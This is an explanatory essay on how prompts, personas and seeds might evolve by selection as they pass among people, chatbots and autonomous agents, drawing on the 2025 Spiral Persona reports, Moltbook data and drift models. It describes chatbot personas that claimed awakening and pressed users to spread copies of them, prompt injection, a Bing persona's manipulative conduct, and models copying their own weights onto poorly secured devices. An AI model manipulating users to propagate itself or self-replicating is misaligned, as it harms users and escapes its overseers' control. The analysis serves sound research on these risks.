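# How agent autonomy could change selection among the texts that language models pass on

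## What does it mean for text to evolve by selection?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. Hundreds of millions of people use such models, mostly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and much of their output leaves the original conversation. People repost instructions that gave them good answers, share a chatbot's poems and declarations on forums, and paste one model's words into another to see the response. Most of these texts spread no further, but a few keep reappearing among people who have never heard of one another.

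Evolution by natural selection is biologists' general account of what happens when some things leave more copies than others. Darwin worked it out for plants and animals, but the reasoning doesn't depend on genes or bodies, so it might also apply to text that passes through language models. The unit that would evolve is a text pattern, meaning a prompt, a description of a character, a phrase, a rule or a belief that can recur in the output of different models. Selection occurs when some text patterns become more common because they have features that get them copied more. Biologists call it drift when some become more common through luck alone, and much of the difficulty in studying selection is distinguishing it from drift.

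### Lewontin's conditions and the meme

The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and how much an individual contributes to later generations is to some degree heritable. A population will change as long as all three hold. The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, which could be genetic or cultural. They also don't require variants to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster.

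Things can evolve without copying themselves. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a molecule of RNA into a mixture of chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. When the mixture also contained a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by roughly 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Texts don't copy themselves either; models and people copy them, as the enzyme copied the RNA.

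A prompt is the text that a person gives a model to work from. Suppose somebody posts the prompt "Before you answer, list what you are unsure of" on a forum, and other people try it, like it and repost it. One of them shortens it and another adds "Share this if it helped," so there is now variation among the copies. If the request to share causes that version to reach more new users than the plain version, then reproduction depends on the variation. If people who pick up the version with the request mostly pass that version on, its copies inherit the advantage. The arithmetic is the same as for the RNA. Suppose that in each round of reposting the version with the request leaves 1.2 copies for every existing one and the plain version leaves 1.0. The ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so if they start out equally common, after ten rounds there are about six copies with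 the request for every plain one.

The same prompt could become common without evolving by selection. A celebrity might happen to post the plain version, and it would spread because of the celebrity's audience, an advantage that the next copy, posted from an ordinary account, would not inherit. People might retype the line from memory so loosely that the request to share drops out half the time. Or each user might ask a chatbot to improve the prompt, and the chatbot might turn every version into the same polished paragraph, so the success of the new prompts would owe little to differences among the old ones. Lewontin's inheritance condition requires that a text which spreads well gives rise to texts that also spread well, though they need not be word-for-word copies.

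The biologist Richard Dawkins applied this kind of reasoning to culture in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), coining the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that passes from one person to another by imitation. The simplest case is the chain letter, which is short and contains an instruction to copy it. Its claims about good and bad luck don't have to be true for people to keep copying it. Letters with more persuasive threats get copied more, whoever wrote them, so nobody need have designed the version now in circulation. Dawkins later distinguished the "replicator" from the "vehicle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that these terms stand for different roles in evolution. A replicator is anything that exists in copies and whose own features affect how many there are. A vehicle is the larger thing in which replicators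 travel and have their effects, as genes do in the body of a deer. The distinction is useful for chatbots because readers easily mistake the character on the screen for the thing that spreads.

### What a copy consists of

What a model writes depends on its weights and the text in its context window. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer fixed during training, and they are the same for every user. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. It contains the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the software has added. Apart from some randomness in the choice of words, all the differences between conversations come from this text. So if someone copies enough of a conversation into a fresh window, the model will usually continue in the same manner.

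What persists may be a persona, a stable character that a model takes on, usually because of a prompt or a long conversation. A persona can have a name, a tone, opinions and a life story. An ordinary chatbot keeps its persona only while the relevant text stays in the context window. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can post, send messages, save files or run code without a person approving each step. Many agents also save memory files and read them again in later sessions, so a persona described in such a file returns every time the agent starts up.

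Files like these are tiny. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on agents that might copy themselves, discusses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew wide attention from late January 2026. It estimates that the text distinguishing one OpenClaw agent from another takes up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the personality files would take a fraction of a second to upload and the weights more than nine days.

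Copying weights is therefore a separate problem with its own obstacles. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic reported on October 12, 2026, that models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps of copying themselves onto poorly secured household devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it only in simplified tests. Copied text, unlike copied weights, depends on somebody else's model to read it. But text takes few resources to copy, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that the files that define an agent can change quite freely and still work, so variation will be plentiful.

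### The Spiral Personas of 2025

Before agents could post and send messages themselves, a text pattern needed a human relay to copy it from one conversation, model or site to another. The fullest account of this process is Adele Lopez's online essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had reportedly become psychotic during long conversations with them. She came to regard the psychosis cases as a related but distinct phenomenon. She more often found a chatbot persona that claimed to have "awakened", talked at length about spirals, recursion and its own awareness, and encouraged its user to bring about more personas of the same kind. She called these Spiral Personas.

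Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, along with a few other websites, and avoided AI assistance in case it corrupted the records. She wrote down 115 cases. She had no sampling frame (a list of a defined population from which to draw at random), and by her own account she had covered only about half of one directory of relevant forums. The cases are good evidence that the pattern existed and of what it looked like, but very weak evidence of how common it was. Lopez put the total at 2,000 to 10,000 in one reply, allowed for tens of thousands in another, and said she had little confidence in the estimate. One participant in the discussion noted that most people write almost nothing online. If the same was true of affected users, a million or more might have gone unseen, but if the persona made its users post heavily, a few thousand was about right.

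Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few in the first months of the year, and then a surge at the start of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model most people then used. She suspected an update that OpenAI had made to the model on March 27. Users credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but it arrived on April 10, slightly too late to explain the start of the surge. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Between April and August, a typical user would report an awakening, introduce the persona on Reddit with a short preamble and a long manifesto, and then take up some project on its behalf. Users called the pair of human and persona a "dyad".

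Many of the projects involved making copies. A "seed" was a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two and often written as pseudocode, meant to produce a Spiral Persona in a new conversation. Dyads wrote, tested and posted seeds. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, which users in these communities complained was less responsive, and found that about half produced a persona with the right sort of manner. A "spore" held more information and defined a particular persona, so that its user could revive it later or move it to another company's model. Most spores were for private use, though some users distributed theirs widely, and guides to making them circulated among people with no technical background. Strings of emoji and alchemical symbols also seemed to serve as very compressed spores.

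A person had to do a lot to produce each new copy. They had to come across a seed, be interested enough to paste it into a chatbot, and keep talking, sometimes for several days, until the persona had a name and a character. Then they had to copy its words, choose a forum and post them there. If moderators removed the post, the user had to try elsewhere or start a new forum. Even when two personas talked to each other, their users had to carry the messages between them. These messages opened and closed with elaborate formulas, which Lopez suspected were there partly to show the user which part to copy and paste.

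The text therefore had to both appeal to a person and work on a model. Let *n* be the number of people who read a posted seed, *p* the share of them who paste it into a chatbot, *m* the share of those attempts in which the model takes up the persona, and *q* the average number of new seeds that each success leads its user to post. The number of new postings per posting is then *n* × *p* × *m* × *q*. With 1,000 readers, one in a hundred of whom tries the seed, a success rate of one half and a new posting from every tenth success, the result is 0.5, and the chain dies out. (The success rate is based on Lopez's handful of trials, and the other values are invented.) A variant whose persona asks its user to share the seed, and so raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.3, brings the result to 1.5, and the chain grows. But a variant that works on the model every time and puts off half the people who would have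 pasted the original leaves the result at 0.5.

In biology, too, success at one level can reduce success at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mould in which a mutant particle crowds out the normal version inside the cell, but cells that contain only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant and selection among whole organisms opposes it, so both versions persist. Similarly, a seed full of pseudocode might do well with models and badly with readers, and a moving plea might do the reverse. Users could look for wordings that do well with both. Their testing of seeds is a form of directed variation, which means changes that a host makes to try to make a text work better. A host is any model, agent or person that holds a text pattern and may pass it on. Lewontin's conditions allow for directed variation because they don't require variation to be blind.

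### Copying or coincidence

Selection could have acted on the seeds, but that does not mean it did. Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists had widely accepted selection on units other than the individual with almost no direct evidence for it, and the same caution applies here. Nobody doubts that the seeds varied, but the evidence for inheritance is weaker, and Lopez was among those who doubted it. If personas came to talk of spirals because they descended from other personas that did, we would expect users to be reading each other's material, but she found little sign of this. Most users seemed absorbed in their own AI and rarely posted about anyone else's. Many of the forums had around ten subscribers, and only the founder posted. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published "their" insights and thought they had been stolen, which is how people would react if the same ideas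 had come up separately in each conversation.

A participant in the discussion compared seeds to prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold on contact. Prions spread but transmit hardly any information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. A seed might likewise only trigger behavior that the model was already ready to produce. Another participant ran a quick test with text from a website that strings together New Age phrases at random. Two models given the text, Qwen3 and o3, answered with more mysticism of the same sort. Passages from two esoteric books, scrambled word by word, had no such effect on any model tried, so the input apparently needed some minimum of coherence. These trials were casual and had no controls, but they suggest that text with no Spiral Persona in its ancestry could trigger something close to the Spiral manner. If so, many of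 the 2025 personas may not have been related by descent.

One user, however, described condensing a persona into a short "personality sigil" and using it to restore the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, four models from different companies. The user reported that models trained to reason at length before answering tended to drop the persona. If this account is accurate, the text did carry a good deal of information. But the user was recalling a months-long altered mental state that they later described as largely manic, and nobody else checked whether the characters matched.

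Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* (2026) that the replicator is the underlying meme and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a seed can be inherited even if the persona it produces comes almost entirely from the model. A person who copies and reposts a seed reproduces it exactly, including whatever made it appealing to readers. Inheritance is in doubt mainly when a persona writes a new seed, because the new text may owe more to the model than to the earlier seed. The case for evolution depends heavily on how often people reposted seeds whole and how often their chatbots wrote new ones, but Lopez's material does not show the proportion.

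### Were the users hosts of a parasite?

Lopez called the relationship parasitic when it harmed the user and also led to more personas. A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist objected that Lopez's essay left out what the users believed. The personas presented themselves as sentient beings in a precarious situation. Users who believed this had an obvious reason to post the personas' manifestos and wake up others like them, much as people send aid to strangers. That may be misguided, but it is altruism, and hosts do not normally choose to help their parasites. Nostalgebraist compared the essay to an account of Christianity that describes it as an infectious kind of text that makes its carriers erect large buildings, but leaves out what Christians believe. Nostalgebraist found the Spiral texts repulsively boring as writing, and concluded that they must have spread because of what people believed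 about them.

Lopez answered that an infected ant might feel happy and eager to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thought that many users acted out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had created and encouraged, although others in the discussion thought it more likely that the AI had reinforced an existing trait. When a reader asked what supported the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she conceded that she might have overstated it and revised the text. This seems right, because calling a case parasitic means claiming that a particular person was harmed. Reddit posts are poor evidence of that, and she had seen very few full transcripts and had not interviewed the users.

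Lewontin's conditions for selection don't require that a text be harmful or that people copy it unwillingly. A text that people repeat out of kindness is still repeated because of its content. Another commenter made this point against nostalgebraist, arguing that the variants that spread best will contain claims to sentience and rights, whether or not those claims are true. Nostalgebraist replied that this was already a theory about human psychology, and that without such a theory, talk of replicators predicts nothing because it gives no way to identify in advance which texts will do well. This good reply strengthens the selectionist account more than it hurts it, because it supplies a candidate for the feature that selection favoured. If users copied out of compassion, seeds containing pleas for help should have spread more than seeds without them. One could check this by collecting seeds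 of both kinds, including those that never spread, and counting reposts. Lopez's records omit the seeds that nobody pasted and the personas that nobody shared, because they begin with personas that had already found a user willing to post for them.

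## What changes when agents pass text on without people?

In 2025 a seed written by one chatbot could not reach another until somebody pasted it there. An agent with a forum account can read a post and publish something based on it without anyone deciding that the text is worth passing on. Somebody still set the agent up, pays for it and may be watching what it does, but people no longer pass on each copy themselves. This could produce more copies of every text, which would not by itself change which texts are copied most. It could also favour different texts, even if the total number of copies stayed the same.

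### Posting, messaging, saving and prompting

An agent that posts a seed on a public feed exposes every agent that reads the feed to it, rather than the single model that a person reaches by pasting it into a chatbot. For example, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments that 47,379 agents wrote in 23 days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They also inspected the code of OpenClaw, which most of these agents ran on, and found that it puts posts into an agent's context window alongside the agent's identity files and stored notes. A post that an agent has just read can therefore affect what it writes next.

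A post reaches whoever reads the feed, but an agent that sends messages can choose the recipient. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten agents out of a hundred pass on a certain text 5% of the time and the other ninety pass it on 0.1% of the time. A message to a random agent then succeeds about 0.6% of the time, so a sender that writes only to the ten needs about an eighth as many messages. It could learn which ones they are from earlier replies. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) quotes from a December 2024 thread in which agents on X were already addressing one another by account name.

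Memory files let agents keep using a text after the session in which they read it. *Autoreflection* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse human culture, reports that an agent posted "You are what you write down" on Moltbook on January 29, 2026. Shared storage also makes a text available to other agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes an OpenAI test agent that came across a message board about ten hours after another agent had set it up, and says that later agents adopted ideas from it. But most of what an agent reads is never saved to a file. Dube and colleagues found that individual Moltbook agents had no lasting memory of their social interactions, so an agent usually lost a text when the context window containing it ended.

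Some agents can also start other models to do part of a job, and they write those models' prompts. Developers train models to follow the instructions in a prompt and to treat documents they find while working as information. A model should obey the sentence "End your report with these three lines" if it is in the prompt, but only take note of it if it is in a forum post. A model that obeys the forum post has fallen for a prompt injection. An agent that writes a text pattern into another model's prompt therefore puts it where that model is most likely to act on it.

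### How many new hosts does each host produce?

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new hosts that each host passes a text pattern to. One can write it as

*R* = *c* × *p* × *D*

where *c* is the number of readers that a host exposes to the text each day, *p* is the chance that a reader takes the text up and passes it on, and *D* is the number of days for which a host stays active. This is the earlier calculation for Spiral seeds with time added: *p* now covers everything from pasting a seed to posting a new one, and 1 is again the threshold between spreading and dying out.

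Two invented cases show how the terms trade off. In the first, a person shows a text to 10 readers a day for a week, and one reader in a hundred does the same, so *R* is 10 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.7. In the second, an agent shows a text to 200 readers a day for three days, and one reader in five hundred does the same, so *R* is 200 × 0.002 × 3 = 1.2. The agents are a fifth as likely as the people to pass the text on and stay active for less than half as long, but each reaches 600 readers instead of 70. If both chains start with 100 hosts, the fifth generation has about 17 hosts among the people and about 250 among the agents.

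To stay in circulation, a text with 70 readers must persuade at least one in 70 to pass it on, while a text with 600 readers needs to persuade only one in 600. Texts that people find too dull to keep in circulation could therefore persist among agents without becoming any more persuasive.

Posting mainly raises *c*. Messaging can raise *p*, because the sender can choose readers who are likely to respond. Prompting also raises *p*, but usually reaches very few readers. If an agent starts three others in a day, and each has an even chance of doing the same with the same text, *R* is 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Saving a text to memory raises *D*, even if only a few hosts do it. If 95 hosts in 100 drop the text after a day and the other five save it and stay active for 60 days, the average *D* is just under four days. With 200 readers a day and a *p* of 0.002, those five hosts raise *R* from 0.4 to about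 1.6.

That last figure is on the high side, because *c* has to count new readers, and an agent that posts the same line to the same feed for two months will run out of them. The formula also multiplies averages, which gives the wrong answer if the largest audiences are unusually receptive or unreceptive. An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee that any particular text will keep spreading. If the number of new hosts per host varies at random around an average of 1.2 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for many independent small chances), about 69% of chains that start from a single host still die out.

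### The speed and strength of selection

If two versions of a prompt both have an *R* of 1.2, both spread, and their relative frequency changes only by chance. So agents could increase copying many times over without causing any selection.

Suppose instead that hosts copy one version 5% more per generation than its rival, and that this version starts as 1% of the copies. Its ratio to the rival starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 generations, or about 94. If people carry the copies and a generation takes a week, the favoured version needs nearly two years to reach half of the total. If agents carry them and a generation takes four hours, it needs about 16 days.

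The advantage is 5% in both cases, so selection has become faster but not stronger. Doubling the advantage to 10% would have less effect than this increase in speed. The favoured version would need 48 generations instead of 94, which at one generation a week is still eleven months. Faster selection also leaves less time to respond. At four hours a generation, the version with the 5% advantage makes up a tenth of the copies after about eight days. Somebody who noticed it then would have about another week before it reached half, compared with most of a year if people were passing on the copies.

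In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) borrows a similar distinction, between changes in selection pressure and changes in evolutionary speed, from work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on how AI might gradually disempower people. Sahoo argues that AI systems can produce and test cultural variants too fast for societies to build defences against the harmful ones. *Memetic Capture* is a position paper without data, and it does not estimate how long a generation lasts on any real platform.

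Researchers can set the strength of selection directly in a simulation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants and who sometimes compare themselves with another user and may copy that user's setup. The chance of copying depends on how much better the other user is doing, and a parameter, β, determines how much that gap matters. When β is 0, a user copies half the time whatever the gap, so setups become common only by luck. When β is 1, the value used in the simulation, a user copies someone who is one unit better off 73% of the time, and when β is 10, almost always. If users made these comparisons twice as often, the population would change twice as fast, but the chances of copying would stay the same. The setups also mutate, so none takes over completely, and the population keeps fluctuating around the types that selection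 favours.

### What people like and what models act on

A seed that agents pass to each other only has to work on models, whereas a Spiral seed first had to appeal to a person. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a survey of natural and artificial forms of cognition, argues that memes could once persist only in human minds and institutions, which tied them to what people could understand and cared about. Language models can now copy and recombine memes cheaply and quickly, and the paper argues that the resulting forms are "no longer tightly aligned with human interests".

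Some of the features that help a text spread among agents have nothing to do with taste. For example, Dube and colleagues mention that the software cuts off what an agent receives from Moltbook at 4,000 characters. An agent may therefore never see a request to share at the end of a longer post, even one that would have moved a person. A text might also spread because it looks like an instruction or resembles what the model was likely to write anyway. Agents that run on the same model probably respond similarly, whereas people may react differently to the same plea. If so, wording that works on one agent will work on thousands, and selection among agents could be stronger than selection among people.

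Agents may also lack a check that operates among people. Sahoo points out that when a belief or custom does enough damage to the people who hold it, their community weakens and the belief or custom usually dies out too, and calls this a weak but real safeguard. A model suffers no harm from what it repeats. A person who spends weeks posting for a persona may lose sleep or friends and stop for that reason, but an agent doing the same stops only if its owner notices the bill or the complaints.

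People's preferences can still indirectly affect which texts agents pass on. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will change how cultural traits arise, spread and survive, and adds that people are meanwhile selecting among AI algorithms. Owners can switch off agents that post junk, and developers can train the next model not to post it. This selects against unwanted texts, but a developer may need months to release a new model, while a text that passes between agents every four hours goes through about 180 generations in a month.

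Owners also influence which texts their agents act on through the files that define each agent. Dube and colleagues list identity files and behavioural instructions among the main determinants of what Moltbook agents write. An agent whose file describes a market analyst will respond to different posts from one whose file describes a poet, even if both run on the same model. A text may therefore spread widely in one part of a network and poorly in another.

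### Agents that repost anything

All this assumes that agents are more likely to pass on some texts than others. If an agent passes on whatever it finds in its context window, *p* is the same for every text. Any text may spread, and some will become much more common than others, but only through drift. Taking people out of the chain would then weaken selection, because people choose what to pass on.

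The exchange on X shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Chaffer and colleagues proposed the term "incentivized symbiosis" in an article published on December 8, 2024. When they searched for the term on December 25, they found several agents using it with one another, and they concluded that agents might already be active participants in cultural discourse. But three of the four messages they quote as containing the term also contain the phrase "Web3 biometrics" and some version of "benefits and challenges". It looks as if each agent was slightly rewording the previous message and would have done so with any term. Chaffer and colleagues found the thread by searching for their own phrase, and they did not count how often it or any competing phrase appeared, so the thread cannot show that the phrase had an advantage.

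Moltbook provides better evidence of indiscriminate behaviour. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9% of comments as low in substance, meaning greetings, promotion, or predictable continuations that added nothing to the post. Another 14.4% had no identifiable topic, for a total of 62.3%. They suggest that what others had interpreted as social learning may be a short-lived effect of whatever is in the agent's context window. But an agent can comment on a post without passing any of it on, and an agent that comments on everything might still be selective about what it reposts or saves. Dube and colleagues did not test for drift, and their figures show only that much of the replying was indiscriminate.

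The same data suggest another reason to expect drift. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all interactions, and Dube and colleagues cite a finding by Li that just four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Whatever a few such accounts happen to repeat will become common. If those four accounts also made 32% of the copies of text patterns, chance would affect which patterns spread at least as much as it would in a population of 40 equally active hosts. A rule of thumb from population genetics is that chance outweighs any advantage smaller than about one divided by the number of hosts, or 2.5% for 40 hosts. A text with a 5% advantage would still tend to become more common, but a 1% advantage would make almost no difference.

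### Agents that imitate and agents that look ahead

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out the mathematics of both processes for a much simpler kind of language model, the *n*-gram model. It records which words follow each short run of words in a collection of texts, and writes new text with the same frequencies. In Riis's analysis, the new text replaces some or all of the old, a new model learns from the result, and the cycle repeats.

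If the model only imitates the collection, no wording has an advantage, and each keeps its share on average, though the shares fluctuate. A word that occurs once in a large collection has about a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round of full replacement, and once it has vanished it can't return. A wording that fills *k* of the *M* places in the collection has probability *k*/*M* of eventually filling all of them, and otherwise disappears. Among agents, for example, a neutral slogan in 10 of 1,000 memory files has a 1% chance of ending up in every file. One of the competing slogans will eventually replace the others even if none is better, so its success is not evidence of selection.

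Replacing less of the collection in each round or making generations longer delays these outcomes but does not change their probabilities. By a standard result in population genetics, if a neutral slogan does spread to all 1,000 places, it takes roughly 2,000 generations of full replacement. That is 38 years at one generation a week and 11 months at one every four hours. Agents would therefore speed up drift as much as they speed up selection.

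Riis ran the recursion on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 rounds of full replacement, the collections retained 41% to 47% of their original vocabulary, but only 17% to 21% of their three-word sequences. Sequences are lost more easily because each one survives only if all its words survive and the model puts them together again. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text in each round, the collections retained 83% to 86% of the vocabulary. A prompt or a persona description is a long sequence, so agents that rewrite such texts in their own words should lose the sequence faster than its individual words. Agents that copy the text verbatim avoid this loss.

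Selection enters Riis's model through agents that look ahead. Such an agent weighs each thing that it might write by the chance that the result will meet with acceptance:

*q* = *p* × *w* / *V*

Here *p* is the share of the time that an imitating agent would choose the item, and *w* is the chance of acceptance if the agent chooses it. In the formula for *R*, *p* meant the chance of passing a text on. *V* is the sum of *p* × *w* over all the options, and dividing by it makes the new shares, *q*, add up to 1. Acceptance might mean that a program passes its tests, that a proof checker approves a proof, or that the text can continue in a familiar way. Riis applies the formula to one word at a time, but the arithmetic is the same for two competing texts.

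Suppose that one text makes up 90% of what agents post and another makes up 10%. The common text has a 0.2 chance of acceptance and the rare one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying *p* by *w* gives 0.18 for the common text and 0.09 for the rare one, which add up to a *V* of 0.27. The rare text's new share is 0.09 / 0.27, or 33%. If the agents learn from these new shares and *w* stays fixed, the rare text's share rises to 69% in the next round and 91% in the one after. Each round multiplies the ratio of the rare text's share to the common text's by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If both texts had the same chance of acceptance, *w* would cancel out and the shares would stay at 90% and 10%.

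The result depends on how many agents look ahead. If only one agent in five does so and the others imitate, the rare text rises from 10% to about 15% in the first round and 20% in the second. Some selection could therefore still occur in a network of mostly undiscriminating agents, but more slowly.

In practice *w* will not stay fixed, and Riis shows that the long-run outcome depends on where it comes from. In what he calls descriptive publication, agents may reason at length before they post but apply no standard beyond what is already common. In normative publication, they score their output against a criterion such as correctness or novelty. Riis compared the two in matched simulations with a five-symbol alphabet and a model that could take in three symbols at a time. Agents that looked ahead supplied 80% of the new text, in blocks of five symbols. In the descriptive run they recycled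 existing blocks, and after 40 rounds nearly all the structure that a three-symbol model could not reproduce had disappeared. In the normative run they published from a fixed target containing longer patterns, which survived. A three-symbol model of the final text still missed 2.57 bits of information per block, out of a maximum of 4.64.

Riis chose the target and held it constant, so the normative run shows that a constant criterion can keep complex patterns in circulation, but not that any real platform has one. Agents that write software have something close to a constant criterion, because their code either passes its tests or fails. A debugging prompt that leads to working code could therefore keep its advantage over many generations. Agents that chat on a feed may have no standard except resemblance to the rest of the feed, in which case even agents that look ahead will reproduce what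 is already common. Riis suggests that in open-ended prose the filter may only strengthen existing social or editorial preferences.

Selection may also affect models that never took part in it. Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next word in the filtered text will learn the shares *q*, as far as its design allows, without repeating the selection. If agents fill the web with a certain turn of phrase, a later model may learn it in training and use it even when no prompt or memory file contains it. This is also inheritance, and its generation time depends on how often developers train new models.

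Riis says that large language models are not *n*-gram models, and compares the theory to the simple, exactly solvable cases researchers use to understand more complicated learning systems. His experiments used the three authors' works and artificial sequences of symbols. He has not tested the theory on agents built from large language models, or measured *w* for anything such agents post.

### People and models in one population

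Most real networks contain both people and agents, and Solé and colleagues outline a model for this case. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of meme *i* in everything that people and language models are producing. It changes over time according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the meme's fitness, meaning how readily it spreads, and *f̄* is the average fitness of all the memes in circulation. The first term is selection: a meme gains ground if it spreads better than average. The second term adds the copies of other memes that turn into meme *i*, and the third subtracts the copies of meme *i* that turn into something else. *M*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme *j* turns into meme *i*.

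People and models enter the equation separately through their memories. Each group has an exposure, *E*ᵢ, to every meme, which changes according to

d*E*ᵢ/d*t* = α(*Nx*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)

where *N* is the total rate at which the population produces text. Exposure rises while a meme is circulating and fades at the rate α when it stops. Solé and colleagues give people a larger α than models, on the grounds that people favour what is recent and models retain old material like an archive. To put invented numbers on this, an α of 0.1 a day means that half the exposure has gone after a week, and an α of 0.005 a day means that this takes about four and a half months. The rate at which one meme turns into another depends on exposure to the original meme and on how similar the two are in meaning or structure.

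Sahoo's example of the long memory of models is "Sydney", the volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Within weeks, news articles and posts had described it and were likely to end up in training data, and researchers found that they could prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo attributes this to the training loop rather than to people, but users had worked to bring the persona out and journalists had written about it, so people did much to spread it.

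The equations do not capture this kind of persistence very well. Exposure affects only the rate of mutation, and the equation multiplies that rate by the current share of the meme that is mutating. If nobody is producing Sydney, its share is zero, and the models' memory of it cannot bring it back. While it still circulates, greater exposure makes it turn into related memes faster, so it loses copies. For a long memory to help a meme survive, *f*ᵢ would also have to depend on exposure. The equation allows that, but Solé and colleagues do not specify it.

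The model also gives each meme a single fitness for the whole population, so a shift from human to machine preferences has to enter through *f*ᵢ. One way is to average a meme's fitness among people and among language models, weighting each by that group's share of the copying. Suppose a moving plea has a fitness of 1.3 among people and 0.9 among language models, while a terse command has 0.8 and 1.2. (These values are invented too.) If people do all the copying, the plea wins easily. As agents take over more of it, the plea's overall fitness falls and the command's rises, until they are equal when agents do 62.5% of the copying. Beyond that point the command wins, although neither the texts nor anyone's preferences have changed. A gradual increase in agent autonomy could thus have little visible effect for some time and then reverse which texts succeed.

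Solé and colleagues did not simulate their equations or fit them to data, so the fitness values are as hypothetical as the acceptance chances in Riis's formula. Counting how often a text appears on a platform would not be enough to estimate either, because a text can be common through drift. As with the Spiral seeds, one would also need a record of the texts that each agent had in its window and did not pass on. Alternatively, one could show agents pairs of texts that differ in a single feature, such as a request to share, and count how often the agents repeat each version.

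## Can a text make the model that reads it copy it?

Some texts cause their own copying. In the simplest case, a prompt leads a model to write a response much like the prompt, so the next model that reads the response receives much the same prompt. Agents also pass on plenty of text for reasons unrelated to its wording, such as when an owner asks for a summary or the software forwards whatever arrives.

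A request to repeat the word "hello" doesn't get itself copied, because the response contains only "hello". The response has to include the request too. Then something has to put the response in front of another model. The human relay did this in 2025, and an agent can do it by sending an email. Chain letters get people to copy them in this way, and so does the MIT licence, which covers much open-source software and requires anyone who copies the software to include the licence.

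Lawyers wrote that licence so that it would be copied. Self-copying texts can also come from an automated search, or appear in models' ordinary output without anyone looking for them. A text that someone wrote to spread shows that models can be made to copy it, but only texts from the other two sources can help show whether text could evolve this ability without anyone planning it.

### Models that talk to themselves

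In the 1990s, Fontana and Buss took random expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and applied them to one another. They found that expressions that copied themselves emerged and took over. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues at LMU Munich looked for the same effect in ordinary language. They used three small open models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In a setup they called a monologue, a program gave a model some starting text, then fed each response back to it as the next prompt.

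The paper defines three kinds of equality between texts. The strictest requires the same tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. A looser one requires the same embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text. The loosest requires only the same meaning, which can be estimated from how close the embeddings are or judged by a person or another model. To compare texts with nearly the same wording, the researchers used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They counted a monologue as self-copying only if an identical text came back at least four times at regular intervals, with or without other texts in between.

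Qwen reached this state after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral took 191 on average. It often produced the same text three times and then a different one, because the program changed the random numbers used to choose its words at every step. These figures come from 15 random starts per model. The paper doesn't report what share of runs converged on self-copying text.

The texts are dull in the examples that Stenzel and colleagues picked by hand. TinyDolphin's response to a string of random letters and numbers was an apology for not understanding and an offer to help. When that response was fed back in, the model produced thanks and another offer, and by the seventh response only thanks and offers remained. Qwen kept producing requests for more details about the task. Mistral's first input was the question of whether AI would take over the world, but by step 119 its responses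 were expressing agreement with its own earlier statements about ethical collaboration. From one step to the next, "essential" changed to "vital" and most of the other words stayed the same. Stenzel and colleagues suspect that Mistral's training pushed it to rephrase slightly, which would prevent exact copies while preserving the meaning.

They also suggest that their results confirm a prediction of meme theory, that texts become established by including requests to repeat them. The printed monologues don't support this, because none of them contains such a request. The models had learned to act as helpful assistants, so they were likely to answer an offer of help with another. This fits the earlier comparison of Spiral seeds to prions, in which the text triggers something that the model was ready to do anyway. A monologue also contains only one text at a time, so no variant can outcompete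 another.

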